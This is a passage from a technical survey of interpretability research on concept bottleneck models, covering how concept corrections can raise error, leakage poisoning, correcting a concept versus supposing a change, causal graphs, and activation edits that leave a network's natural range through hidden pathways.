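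### Correcting only some of the concepts

A user rarely checks every concept. L_int rewards good answers when all the values are correct, but it does not directly constrain the answers when only some have been corrected. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues examined these intermediate cases in October 2026. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the change in average loss, η(S) = R_S − R_∅, where R_S is the loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the loss before any. Harm is positive if the corrections make the answers worse. They call it endpoint harm when S contains every listed concept and partial harm when it does not.

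They also prove, with a small example, that sufficiency and localization do not rule out harm. A listed concept C and an unlisted factor U are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is C + 3U (the proof allows any multiplier above 1). The encoder predicts C but is occasionally wrong. The side channel Z is 1 if U differs from the *predicted* concept and 0 if they match. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept value it receives.

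Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the correct answer is 1, but the encoder wrongly predicts C = 0. U matches the prediction, so Z = 0. From the predicted concept and Z, the label predictor decodes U as 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, Z stays at 0, so the label predictor decodes U as 1 and outputs 4, which is off by 3. The accurate correction increases the error because the side channel Z stores U relative to the encoder's original prediction.

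If the encoder is wrong in 1% of cases, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Localization holds exactly in this example, and the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit required for sufficiency. The harm grows without bound as the multiplier increases.

This is a strong objection to calling such leakage benign, but a weaker one to the training method. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept variables alone guarantees a good response, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The example has only one listed concept, so correcting it corrects them all. L_int would penalise this failure and push the side channel towards storing U directly.

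Experiments with partial corrections provide evidence against relying on L_int alone. For each of their 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, Verghese and colleagues trained three hybrid models and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Adding L_int reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 attributes now helped slightly. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model still did worse at one or more points than with no corrections.

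They therefore added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. In training, it picks a random set of already corrected concepts S and one more concept i, and adds

max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

This loss adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before edits was about 78% in all three models. L_int made the concept predictions somewhat less accurate (a mean squared error of 0.156 instead of 0.141), and the added loss reversed part of this decline.

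The harm was common but small. The percentages count any increase in loss above 0.00000001, and a rise of 0.0054, averaged over the test photographs, lowers the probability given to the right species by about half a percent of its value. The harm in single cases can be much larger. The random orders may also exaggerate the problem, since correcting one attribute at a time can produce combinations that no bird has, such as two incompatible bill shapes. Real users would choose what to correct, and the study does not show whether their choices would be safer.

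Harm increased as concept sets became less complete. Among the bird models, those whose concept sets left more uncertainty about the species had more endpoint harm, more partial harm and more harmful orders. In artificial data with five listed concepts, giving unlisted concepts more influence on the answer raised endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the size of the worst partial harm. Verghese and colleagues suggest that when more of the answer depends on the side channel, the label predictor learns to rely on how the side channel and the predicted concepts vary together, and an edit changes only the predicted concepts.

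### Leakage poisoning

All of these tests used inputs like the training data. Corrections would be especially useful on unusual inputs, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. In a plain concept bottleneck model, the noise stops affecting the prediction once every concept is corrected, because the label predictor then receives the same numbers as it would for a clean image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2025 that correcting the concepts raised these models' accuracy on noisy images to match their accuracy on clean ones.

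Concept embedding models did not recover in this way and remained much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept correct. An edit selects the vector cᵢ⁺(x) or cᵢ⁻(x), but the network has computed both from the noisy image. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. Suppose, for example, that a knee grade is the spur value plus a side-channel value z, which lies between 0 and 1 on clean x-rays. If noise drives z to 7, the grade is wrong by at least 6 even after a radiologist corrects the spur value.

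These models are accurate with short concept lists because information that survives an edit can supply what the concepts lack. That same information can also carry the noise past the correction. L_int does not guarantee that this won't happen, because it measures the error only on training inputs.

The researchers propose that after a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. If it is less accurate, predicting from the corrected concepts alone, without the image, would work better.

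Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use the extra information only when it is trustworthy. Each concept has two fixed vectors, c̄ᵢ⁺ and c̄ᵢ⁻, which are the same for every input. The model adds an input-dependent vector to each, scaled down when the concept prediction is uncertain:

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) × rᵢ⁺(x)

The vector cᵢ⁻ has the same form. H is the prediction's uncertainty in bits. When p̂ᵢ = 0.99, H is 0.08 and 92% of the input-dependent part remains. When p̂ᵢ = 0.5, H is 1 and only the fixed vector remains. This design relies on the researchers' observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images. Training also includes random edits, random removal of the input-dependent parts, and a loss on the answer computed only from the fixed vectors that the true concept values select. This loss resembles L_int with the side channel closed. It too can make variables effective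 by construction, and MixCEM still responded strongly to edits when the researchers removed the concept loss.

On clean images with 22 bird concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate before corrections, level with the concept embedding model. When the researchers changed up to 5% of the colour values in each image to their maximum or minimum, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the concept embedding model's to 24.1%. The differences were larger after corrections, and the researchers report that MixCEM improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on noisy animal photographs with nine concepts. MixCEM also responded better to corrections on blurred, rotated and low-resolution images.

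MixCEM was also tested on two harder shifts. On birds with swapped backgrounds, as in Koh and colleagues' test, MixCEM with all 22 concepts corrected beat the best competing embedding model by more than 10 points. Before corrections, though, a model that represents concepts without input-dependent vectors did better than MixCEM with the full concept list. In the other test, the models trained on groups of 11 handwritten digits and judged whether the sum exceeded a threshold. They had concepts for only five of the digits, and the test digits came from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts correct, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points above the concept embedding model's, but that model had been hard to train on this task at all. MixCEM led the two stronger competitors by about 7 and 3 points.

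MixCEM does not remove the problem. It sometimes fell below the minimum standard on two datasets with unreliable concept labels, and with short concept lists it did not always regain its accuracy on clean images. Experts also cannot correct a concept if the image is too degraded for them to recognise it. The scaling depends on the encoder being uncertain when it should be, so a confidently wrong prediction on an unusual image leaves the side channel open.

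### Other routes on noisy and shifted inputs

Input information can also reach the answer through the label predictor's weights. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) tests LICEM, a model that predicts the answer using a linear formula with weights it computes separately for each input. Suppose such a model grades knees as w(x) × spur, and w(x) is about 1 on clean x-rays. If noise changes w(x) to 40, a correct spur value of 2 gives a grade of 80.

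The experiments used four tasks with numerical answers and known rules. In one, the horizontal position of a pendulum is 8 × sin(angle) + 10. When the test inputs were mixed half and half with random noise, LICEM's average error rose from less than 2 to about 100. It recovered poorly even with every concept correct, although all the label predictors had been trained on true concept values. Models that used the true formulas, or close approximations found by searching the data, did recover.

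Some of these models use the input to choose among several formulas, which gives them a side channel too. This channel is narrow, because a choice among four formulas can convey at most 2 bits, whereas freely computed weights can convey almost anything about the input, including the noise. In a task with two handwritten digits and an arithmetic sign between them, the concepts cover only the digits, so the choice of formula has to supply the sign.

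The form of the label predictor also mattered in a test on photographs. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, replaced the usual weighted sum with a separate curve for each concept, so that a score can have little effect until it passes a threshold. On a two-class bird dataset whose test images differ from the training images, accuracy with about three concepts per class was 69%, compared with 54% for a weighted sum. With ten concepts, the gap was under 3 points. They report that corrections also worked better in their model on these images, although its concept scores can still leak information about the answer.

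## Related concepts: correcting a mistake versus supposing a change

An edit in a plain concept bottleneck model changes one concept and leaves the others as the encoder predicted them. Whether the others should stay fixed depends on what the edit means. If a birdwatcher corrects "yellow body" from absent to present, she is telling the model about the bird in the photograph. A bird with a yellow body probably has a yellow crown too, so the crown prediction should also change. If she instead asks how the model would classify the same bird with its body dyed yellow, the crown should stay as it is.

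### Two meanings of one edit

Suppose two concepts, a and b, agree in 90% of cases, whichever value a has. For one case, the model predicts 0 for both. It then applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), to the score 2a + 2b − 3, which gives a 0.05 probability of a positive answer. An editor sets a to 1. If b stays at 0, the probability rises to 0.27. If b also moves to 0.9, it rises to 0.69.

The second result suits a correction, because the true value of a is 1 and b is also 1 in nine out of ten such cases. However, moving b to 0.9 assumes that the encoder's reading of b carries no information. If the encoder misreads b only 5% of the time, independently of its mistake about a, Bayes' rule gives 0.32 for b and 0.41 for the answer. If the encoder got a wrong because the image is hard to read, its reading of b deserves less weight, and b should end up closer to 0.9.

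For a supposition, the right result depends on whether a causes b. If it does not, b should stay at 0 and the answer is 0.27. If it does, and nothing else links a and b, b should change with a and the answer is 0.69.

A correction can change beliefs about causes as well as effects, because an effect is evidence about its cause. Say 20% of patients smoke, and 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a cough. Learning that a patient coughs raises the probability that he smokes from 20% to 60%, but supposing that a dusty room made him cough leaves it at 20%. This is again the difference between P(y | c) and P(y | do(c)), except that y is now another concept instead of the answer.

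When two concepts are related by definition, an edit to one should also update the other, whether the edit corrects a mistake or supposes a change. A wing cannot be both entirely black and entirely white, so setting "entirely black" to 1 means setting "entirely white" to 0. Chen and Zhao handle this by treating colour as a single variable with several possible values.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of edit by where the new value comes from. A correction sets the concept to its true label, while a do-intervention sets it to a constant. The paper's formulas for the edited concept are otherwise identical, since the concept takes the new value with certainty in both cases, so any practical difference must appear in the other concepts.

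To suppose a change in one particular case, we need to know more than which variable causes which. *scCBGM* (2026), which concerns edits to the gene activity of single cells, describes this as changing one cause while keeping everything else fixed, including the unobserved background. Suppose a causes b, and b copies a except in the 10% of cases where some hidden factor reverses it. In the present case both are 0, so nothing reversed b. If a had been 1, b would certainly have been 1, and the answer would have been 0.73. But b might instead depend on a separate 90% chance that applies only when a is 1. We then can't infer anything about that chance from b's present value, and b should be 0.9. Both mechanisms would produce the same results in any experiment that sets a in a large group. According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), exact answers to such questions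 require a fully specified causal model, while a causal graph with probabilities attached can predict only the effects of interventions.

### Spreading a correction to correlated concepts

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network, the realignment module, between the concept values and the label predictor. After each correction, the module takes the corrected values and the encoder's predictions for the remaining concepts, and outputs new predictions for those remaining concepts. It never overwrites a value that the user entered.

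To train the module, the researchers simulate a series of corrections on training images and penalise errors in the concepts after each step, so the module learns correlations from the concept labels in the training data. Because it also receives the encoder's predictions, it can learn how much weight to give them, as in the calculation that put b at 0.32. The module treats an edit as correcting a mistake, and its training doesn't cover causal relationships.

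The table shows how many corrections sequentially trained models need to reach several targets when the most uncertain concepts are corrected first. For birds, each correction covers a group of related attributes.

| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: concept loss cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Birds: 93.9% accuracy, the level with all concepts correct | about 24 | about 16 |
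| Animals: concept loss cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
| Animals: 98% accuracy | 19 | 12 |

On photographs of celebrities' faces, the module reduced the concept loss, totalled over the whole series of corrections, by only 4%, compared with 53% on birds and 73% on animals. Singhi and colleagues point to the small number of face concepts (eight) and their noisy labels. Another likely reason is that the bird and animal labels are the same for every image of a species, so a few true values are nearly enough to determine the rest. The face labels describe individual photographs, as a doctor's corrections would, so the improvements on birds and animals are probably larger than most users could expect.

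The module also adapts to the order of corrections used in training. A module trained with uncertain concepts corrected first still helped when users corrected concepts in random order, but it helped less than a module trained on random corrections.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the correlations into the encoder. For each image, it predicts a mean raw score for every concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together. A correction then updates the other scores by the standard rule for a normal distribution. With two concepts, the rule is

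new mean of b = mean of b + (covariance of a and b / variance of a) × (entered score for a − mean of a)

This also implements correction. The covariance comes from fitting the concept labels given the image, so it describes the correlation between concepts that remains after the encoder has used the image. A correction needs this correlation because it shows which concepts the encoder tends to get wrong together.

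The entered score must be chosen carefully because it now affects every related concept. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can move scores in the wrong direction. If the encoder already scores a at 5 and the 95th percentile is 3, confirming that a is present lowers its score by 2. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, it also lowers b's score by 1.6. Vandenhirtz and colleagues require the score to move towards the true value and stay within a 99% confidence region, which for a single concept means within about 2.6 standard deviations of its starting score. With the same variances and correlation, if both scores start at −2 (a probability of 0.12), correcting a to "present" raises its score to 0.58 and b's to 0.06 (a probability of 0.52). The label predictor still receives a as exactly 1.

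On bird images and everyday photographs, accuracy rose faster than in plain models as corrections were made, especially over the first few. On both, computing a separate covariance for each image worked better than using one for the whole dataset. A single covariance was slightly better only on artificial data with fixed correlations.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the covariance to an already trained model and leaves the rest unchanged. On bird data, this raised average accuracy over the whole series of corrections from 95.5% to 96.8%. Training a stochastic model from the start gave about the same average but took more than ten times as long. After only a few corrections, the post-hoc model was less accurate than the one trained from the start. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) spreads edits along a learned graph, but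 its links represent correlations, so it is also a method for correcting mistakes.

Spreading a correction to other concepts makes an editor's mistakes more harmful. If both concepts in the example are 0 and someone wrongly sets a to 1, the answer rises from 0.05 to 0.69 with spreading, but only to 0.27 without it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet account for the user's uncertainty.

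### Passing a supposition on to effects

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* arranges the concepts and the answer in a causal graph. The model computes each variable that has causes in the graph as a weighted sum of those causes, with weights that depend on the input. An edit replaces a concept's equation with the entered value. The model then recomputes all variables downstream of that concept and leaves those upstream unchanged.

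Editing a concept this way is Pearl's do-operation, so the edit supposes a change. The researchers nevertheless use it mainly for corrections, which they describe as a special case of do in which the entered value happens to be true. That description fits the edited concept but omits what a correction reveals about the concept's causes. For example, if a doctor corrects "cough" to present, the model does not raise its estimate that the patient smokes.

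To build the graph, an algorithm first searches the concept labels for a graph that fits their correlations. Such data often isn't enough to determine the direction of a link, so the researchers ask a language model about each undecided link ten times, supplying retrieved documents, and take the most common answer. The language model can also delete a link that it classifies as a mere correlation.

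One of their tests does concern a supposition. They invented a biased hiring rule for photographs of faces. Under the rule, attractiveness affects who counts as qualified, and only qualification and a pointy nose affect who should be hired, so attractiveness should make no difference when qualification is held fixed. With qualification fixed, switching attractiveness from absent to present changed the hiring prediction by an average of 0.0% in the causally reliable model, 14.8% in a stochastic model, and 21.9% in a plain model with a linear label predictor. The zero follows from the causally reliable model's design, because attractiveness can affect its hiring prediction only through qualification. The test shows that the model's predictions follow its graph, which was correct here because the researchers had written the rule.

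Chen and Zhao also start from a causal graph, which they assume is known and omits no common causes. They point out that the exact effect of an edit on the other concepts, given the image, depends on how the edit would change the image, which a concept bottleneck model does not represent. They therefore combine two approximations: the encoder's predictions, which use the image but ignore the edit's effects, and probabilities from the graph, which include those effects but ignore the image. The method raises the first to the power 1 − α and the second to the power α, multiplies them, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

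Suppose a causes b, the encoder gives b a probability of 0.05, and the graph gives it 0.9 when a is 1. Setting a to 1 then moves b to 0.20 with α = 0.3 and to 0.84 with α = 0.9. If a does not cause b, and b is present in half of all cases, editing a with α = 0.9 still moves b from 0.05 to 0.43, because the method pulls every unedited concept towards its usual frequency. That makes sense when the encoder is unreliable, but it is wrong when supposing a change to a case that was encoded correctly.

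On ordinary images, this method and its competitors performed about equally. When the images were turned upside down, the encoders' accuracy on handwritten digits fell from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, Chen and Zhao's model beat the next best by 23% at predicting the sum of two digits. Accuracy on these images kept rising as α increased to 1, where the model ignores the encoder's predictions for the unedited concepts. Much of the advantage therefore probably came from giving less weight to an encoder that was usually wrong.

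These experiments provide little evidence about whether causal direction helped. In both studies, the researchers corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards, so they corrected all of a concept's causes before the concept itself. In that order, if the graph omits no common causes, learning the corrected values has the same implications for the remaining concepts as setting them. The implications would have differed if the researchers had started with effects, such as the cough.

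Intervention accuracy measures only corrections, so a supposition needs a different test. *scCBGM* describes one that generates each simulated case twice, with the same random background but a different value for one concept.

### When the correlation fails

Any method that spreads corrections will sometimes overwrite a correct value. Shin and colleagues discuss rare black terns with white underparts. If a user corrects the wings to black on one of these birds, a method that has learned the usual pattern will push the underparts towards black as well. In the two-concept example, the true value of b is 0 in one out of ten cases where a is 1, and in those cases moving b to 0.9 makes the answer worse. The user can prevent this by confirming b, since both the realignment module and the stochastic model keep the values a user has entered. Checking a concept the model already has right is therefore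 more useful in these models than in a plain one.

The problem is worse if the correlation changes between training and use. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test in which models judge whether a digit is odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. Every model's encoder learned the false pattern. When the researchers entered the correct digit, the causally reliable model judged about 90% of the images correctly and improved more than any other. The search algorithm had linked colour to oddness because the two were correlated in the training data, but the language model had deleted the link, so the improvement depended on knowledge from outside the data.

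### When the causal graph is wrong

Data on *a* and *b* alone fit "*a* causes *b*" and "*b* causes *a*" equally well. If the graph's arrow points the wrong way, a supposition about *a* gives 0.69 instead of the correct 0.27.

Such errors are common in learned graphs. The graph-learning procedure for causally reliable models was tested on simulated data from networks with known links. For a network of interacting proteins with 17 true links, the search algorithm made 17 mistakes. The language model reduced these to 7, and a newer one, GPT-5, reduced them to about 3. For a hail-forecasting network with 66 links, 22 mistakes remained with or without the language model's help. These graphs were still much closer to the truth than the structure of a plain bottleneck, in which every concept directly causes the answer and no concept causes another. That structure has 23 mistakes for the protein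 network and 117 for the hail network.

Ordinary accuracy barely changes when the graph is wrong. The researchers deliberately flipped, added or removed links in five networks. On one about lung disease, accuracy was 71.8% with 5% of the links altered and 70.2% with all of them altered, and the other four networks showed similarly small changes. The researchers conclude that the model is robust to errors in the graph, but they measured accuracy without editing the model's internal variables, so the test does not show that such edits would still have the right effects. The model can predict well with almost any graph because the weights in its equations depend on the input.

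### Combinations absent from the training data

A supposition can also separate two concepts that always matched in training, like the spur and hardening values in the earlier knee example. If a and b had agreed in every training example, the scores 2a + 2b − 3, 4a − 3 and 4b − 3 would have given identical answers. But if someone sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0, the three scores give probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.05.

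A correction that also moves b to 1 gives 0.73 with all three. Another reason updating correlated concepts helps with corrections is that it keeps the edited list close to combinations the label predictor has learned from. Updating them does not help with a supposition that has to separate the two concepts.

A causal graph can determine which of the three scores to use. If the graph shows that a directly affects the answer and b does not, the model has to use 4a − 3. The result is then only as reliable as that part of the graph, since no training example tested it.

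## Edits that push activations outside their natural range

A "what if" edit can separate two concepts that always matched in training, so the label predictor receives a combination of values that no real case produced. The same can happen in any layer of any network, even if its activations have no names. A layer's natural range is the set of activation patterns it produces on unedited real inputs. Later layers are normally trained only on these patterns. When an edit pushes activations outside this range, the network may still give the expected answer, but through units that play no part in its ordinary computation.

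### How an edit leaves the range

An edit can produce an unnatural combination of activations even when each activation has an ordinary value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a disc in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its patterns for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. An edit combines the first activation from one real pattern with the second from another. If the real patterns are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, the edited pattern is c + (r, r). This is r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

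Most swaps are less extreme. If both patterns are random points spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of swaps end up outside it. Grant and colleagues also prove that a set of patterns contains all its own swaps only if it includes every combination of the values that each activation can take. A convex set, one without holes or dents, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If two activations rise and fall together, their patterns form a tilted band, so some swaps must fall outside it.

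Taken literally, the definition rules out nearly every edit. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that adding a steering vector to a language model's activations almost surely produces activations that no prompt can. Prompts can be listed one by one, so the real activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one. The proof leaves open whether some prompt produces nearly the same activations, so the useful questions are how far an edit moves activations from real ones and whether that distance matters.

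### How far common edits go

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of edit in language models, including mean-difference and learned-subspace edits. A mean-difference edit adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. A learned-subspace edit uses values from another run to replace only the part of the activations that a training procedure has picked out.

The third kind uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of features. Its encoder E turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature values, and its decoder D turns the list back into a vector, h′ = D(E(h)). Training pushes h′ towards h and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the concept shared by the texts that activate it, such as baseball. To edit the concept, they change that feature's value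 and write the decoded vector into the model.

Grant and colleagues compared edited and real activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three kinds of edit, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of real activations. In the sparse autoencoder case, they had not changed any feature, so encoding and decoding alone caused the shift. Activations could also shift by crowding into one part of their natural range without leaving it, so the researchers measured how far each edited vector lay from its nearest real ones. They stress that the results do not make the methods invalid.

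In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the autoencoder's error with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the distance between decoded and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

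Activations can have natural means and covariances and still be unnatural. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, generated random vectors with the same means and covariances as real activations. Many layers shortened the random vectors but moderately lengthened the real ones. At the layers where the two were easiest to distinguish, the change in length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model.

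### Departures that do no harm

The toy label predictor from earlier computes the grade as 0.5 × spur + 0.8 × narrowing. Adding 8 to the spur value and subtracting 5 from the narrowing value gives an impossible knee, but the grade stays the same because 0.5 × 8 = 0.8 × 5. In general, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. Grant and colleagues extend this to everything after the edit. With ψ for the later computation and X for a set of activations, a change v is behaviourally null if

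ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

A new combination can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information in a value. Suppose they use only the sign of activation b. On real inputs, b is 2 when a is high and 0.5 when a is low. Copying b = 0.5 into a run with high a creates a combination that never occurs on real inputs, but b is still positive, so the output does not change.

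Moving activations outside their natural range is sometimes desirable. To confirm that a network ignores a direction, for example, a researcher has to move the activations along it. Another example is correcting concepts in an independently trained concept bottleneck model. The encoder outputs scores such as 0.97, so a list of exact zeros and ones lies outside its natural range, but the label predictor trained on such lists.

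Language models may also correct some unnatural activations. Finlayson and colleagues found that, after passing through more layers, their random vectors grew at nearly the same rate as real activations. They infer that later layers move unusual activations towards natural regions, which would explain why a model can still write coherent text after a crude edit. The evidence is indirect because it is largely based on changes in vector length. If they are right, an edit's effect depends on which natural region the activations end up in, so a small edit might do almost nothing while a slightly larger one changes the answer.

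### A hidden pathway in a small network

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, followed by three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

- Unit 1: max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a score above zero means class A. Real inputs produce only four patterns, two for each class. The average A pattern is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] and the average B pattern is [0, 0, 1, 0.5]. A mean-difference edit from B to A therefore adds [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

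| Pattern | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the edit, the network answers A for both B patterns, so a researcher who checked only the answers would count it as a complete success. But for B1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every real input. Grant and colleagues call this kind of route a hidden pathway. The edit shows that the network can output A this way, but not how it recognises real A inputs.

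For B2, the score comes from unit 1, which also produces the score of the real pattern A1. But the edited pattern keeps h₄ = 0.5 from B2, whereas h₄ is 0 in both real A patterns. Without that leftover value, unit 1 would be inactive too.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project each edited pattern onto the line between A1 and A2, moving it to the nearest point on that line. Both edited patterns land on the midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The midpoint scores 0, so the answer is no longer A, and they conclude that the original flip depended on leaving the natural range. This check is weaker than it looks, because the network does not assign the midpoint to A even though it is the average of two real A patterns. Every other point on the line scores above zero. The projection also cancels the flip for B2, although that flip used a unit that real A inputs use.

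Edits can also expose hidden effects of units that are active on real inputs. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the sign of h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄ determines the output, and h₁ always equals h₂ on real inputs. The pattern [1, 1, 1, 1] gives 1 and [3, 3, −1, −1] gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second pattern into the first produces [1, 3, 1, 1], which gives −1. The edit makes h₂ appear to determine the output, although h₁ cancels its effect on real inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

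### Changes that appear only in another context

An edit can also have effects that a test misses because they need a different context. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They extend the small network with a context signal v and a third class, C. Writing u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the outputs of the three units, the class scores are:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + v − 1

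The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. After the edit to B1, u₃ is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. A and B both score 0.25, so the answer is A if v is at most 0.75 and C if v is higher. On real patterns u₃ is 0, and C can win only if v exceeds 1.25. If a researcher tests the edit only with v near zero, it appears to work, but at v = 1 it gives C, which neither class of real input would give.

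No one can test an edit in every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their edits in varied contexts and report how far the edited activations depart from real ones, not counting differences that don't affect later layers.

### Why distance does not identify harmful edits

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the seemingly natural rule of discarding edits that land far from real activations. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit switches on only above a threshold that none of the test prompts reaches, so planting them does not change the models' answers to those prompts. The models choose between "he" and "she" in one task and between "is" and "are" in the other. After an edit produced the desired answer, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer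 flipped back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from real activations at the edited layer did not reliably identify edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting these edits, which is worse than chance, because the edits tended to lie closer to real activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger one. Grant and colleagues proposed a different test, which adds the out-of-range part of an edit to real activations and checks whether the output changes. Its AUC varied from 0.23 to 0.87.

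Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while holding each later unit within the range it has on real prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In the small ReLU network, unit 3 is always 0 for real A patterns. Holding it at 0 reduces the score of the edited B1 from 0.5 to 0, which exposes the hidden pathway. The edited B2 keeps its score because 0.25 is an ordinary value for unit 1.

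This test reached an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed single units out of range, partly because it is designed to detect out-of-range units. When every unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC on the three larger models dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70. First moving the later activations towards nearby real patterns raised the AUC in most settings, but not reliably in all.

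Planted pathways show how edits could go wrong, but not how often they do. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on units outside their natural range. The same criterion caught 80% to 94% of edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when planted pathways pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of unit values was unnatural. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence against single-unit pathways on these tasks, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations.

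Edits found by training need more scrutiny, because training rewards any edit that produces the right answer. When Liu and Chen trained learned-subspace edits on the pronoun task in models with single-unit pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes drew most of their effect from the planted units. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped less when the researchers prevented training from using the directions that carry the real signal. It lowered the success rate, in one case from 66% to 17%, but at least 92% of the remaining successes on that task still relied on the planted units.

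### Training edits to stay close to real activations

Grant and colleagues reduce departures with a counterfactual latent loss. For an edit that should produce certain concept values, they collect real inputs that have those values and average their activations. The average, h_CL, is the target for the edited activations ĥ:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this loss, with a small weight, to the usual loss for learning which part of the activations to replace. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the edited activations stayed closer to their natural range, and the edits remained about as accurate.

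A second version applies the loss only to the parts of the activations that carry the concepts. The researchers tried it on artificial data with ten classes, using a small network and no loss on the answer. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits produced the expected answer in 99.9% of cases, compared with 99.7% for ordinary training.

They then trained edits on one group of classes and tested them on another. Edits trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, with accuracy falling by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 of distance. This supports using the distance as a warning sign, but it does not show that distance caused the failures, because the runs also differed in their training loss and in the classes they trained on.

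Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the second version has worked only in simple artificial settings and that the loss reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones. They have no general method for telling which departures are harmful, and a hidden pathway can still be active even when the departure is smaller. The target can also be a problem. In the small ReLU network, the average of the real A patterns is [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which the network does not classify as A.

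### Following the natural range in language models

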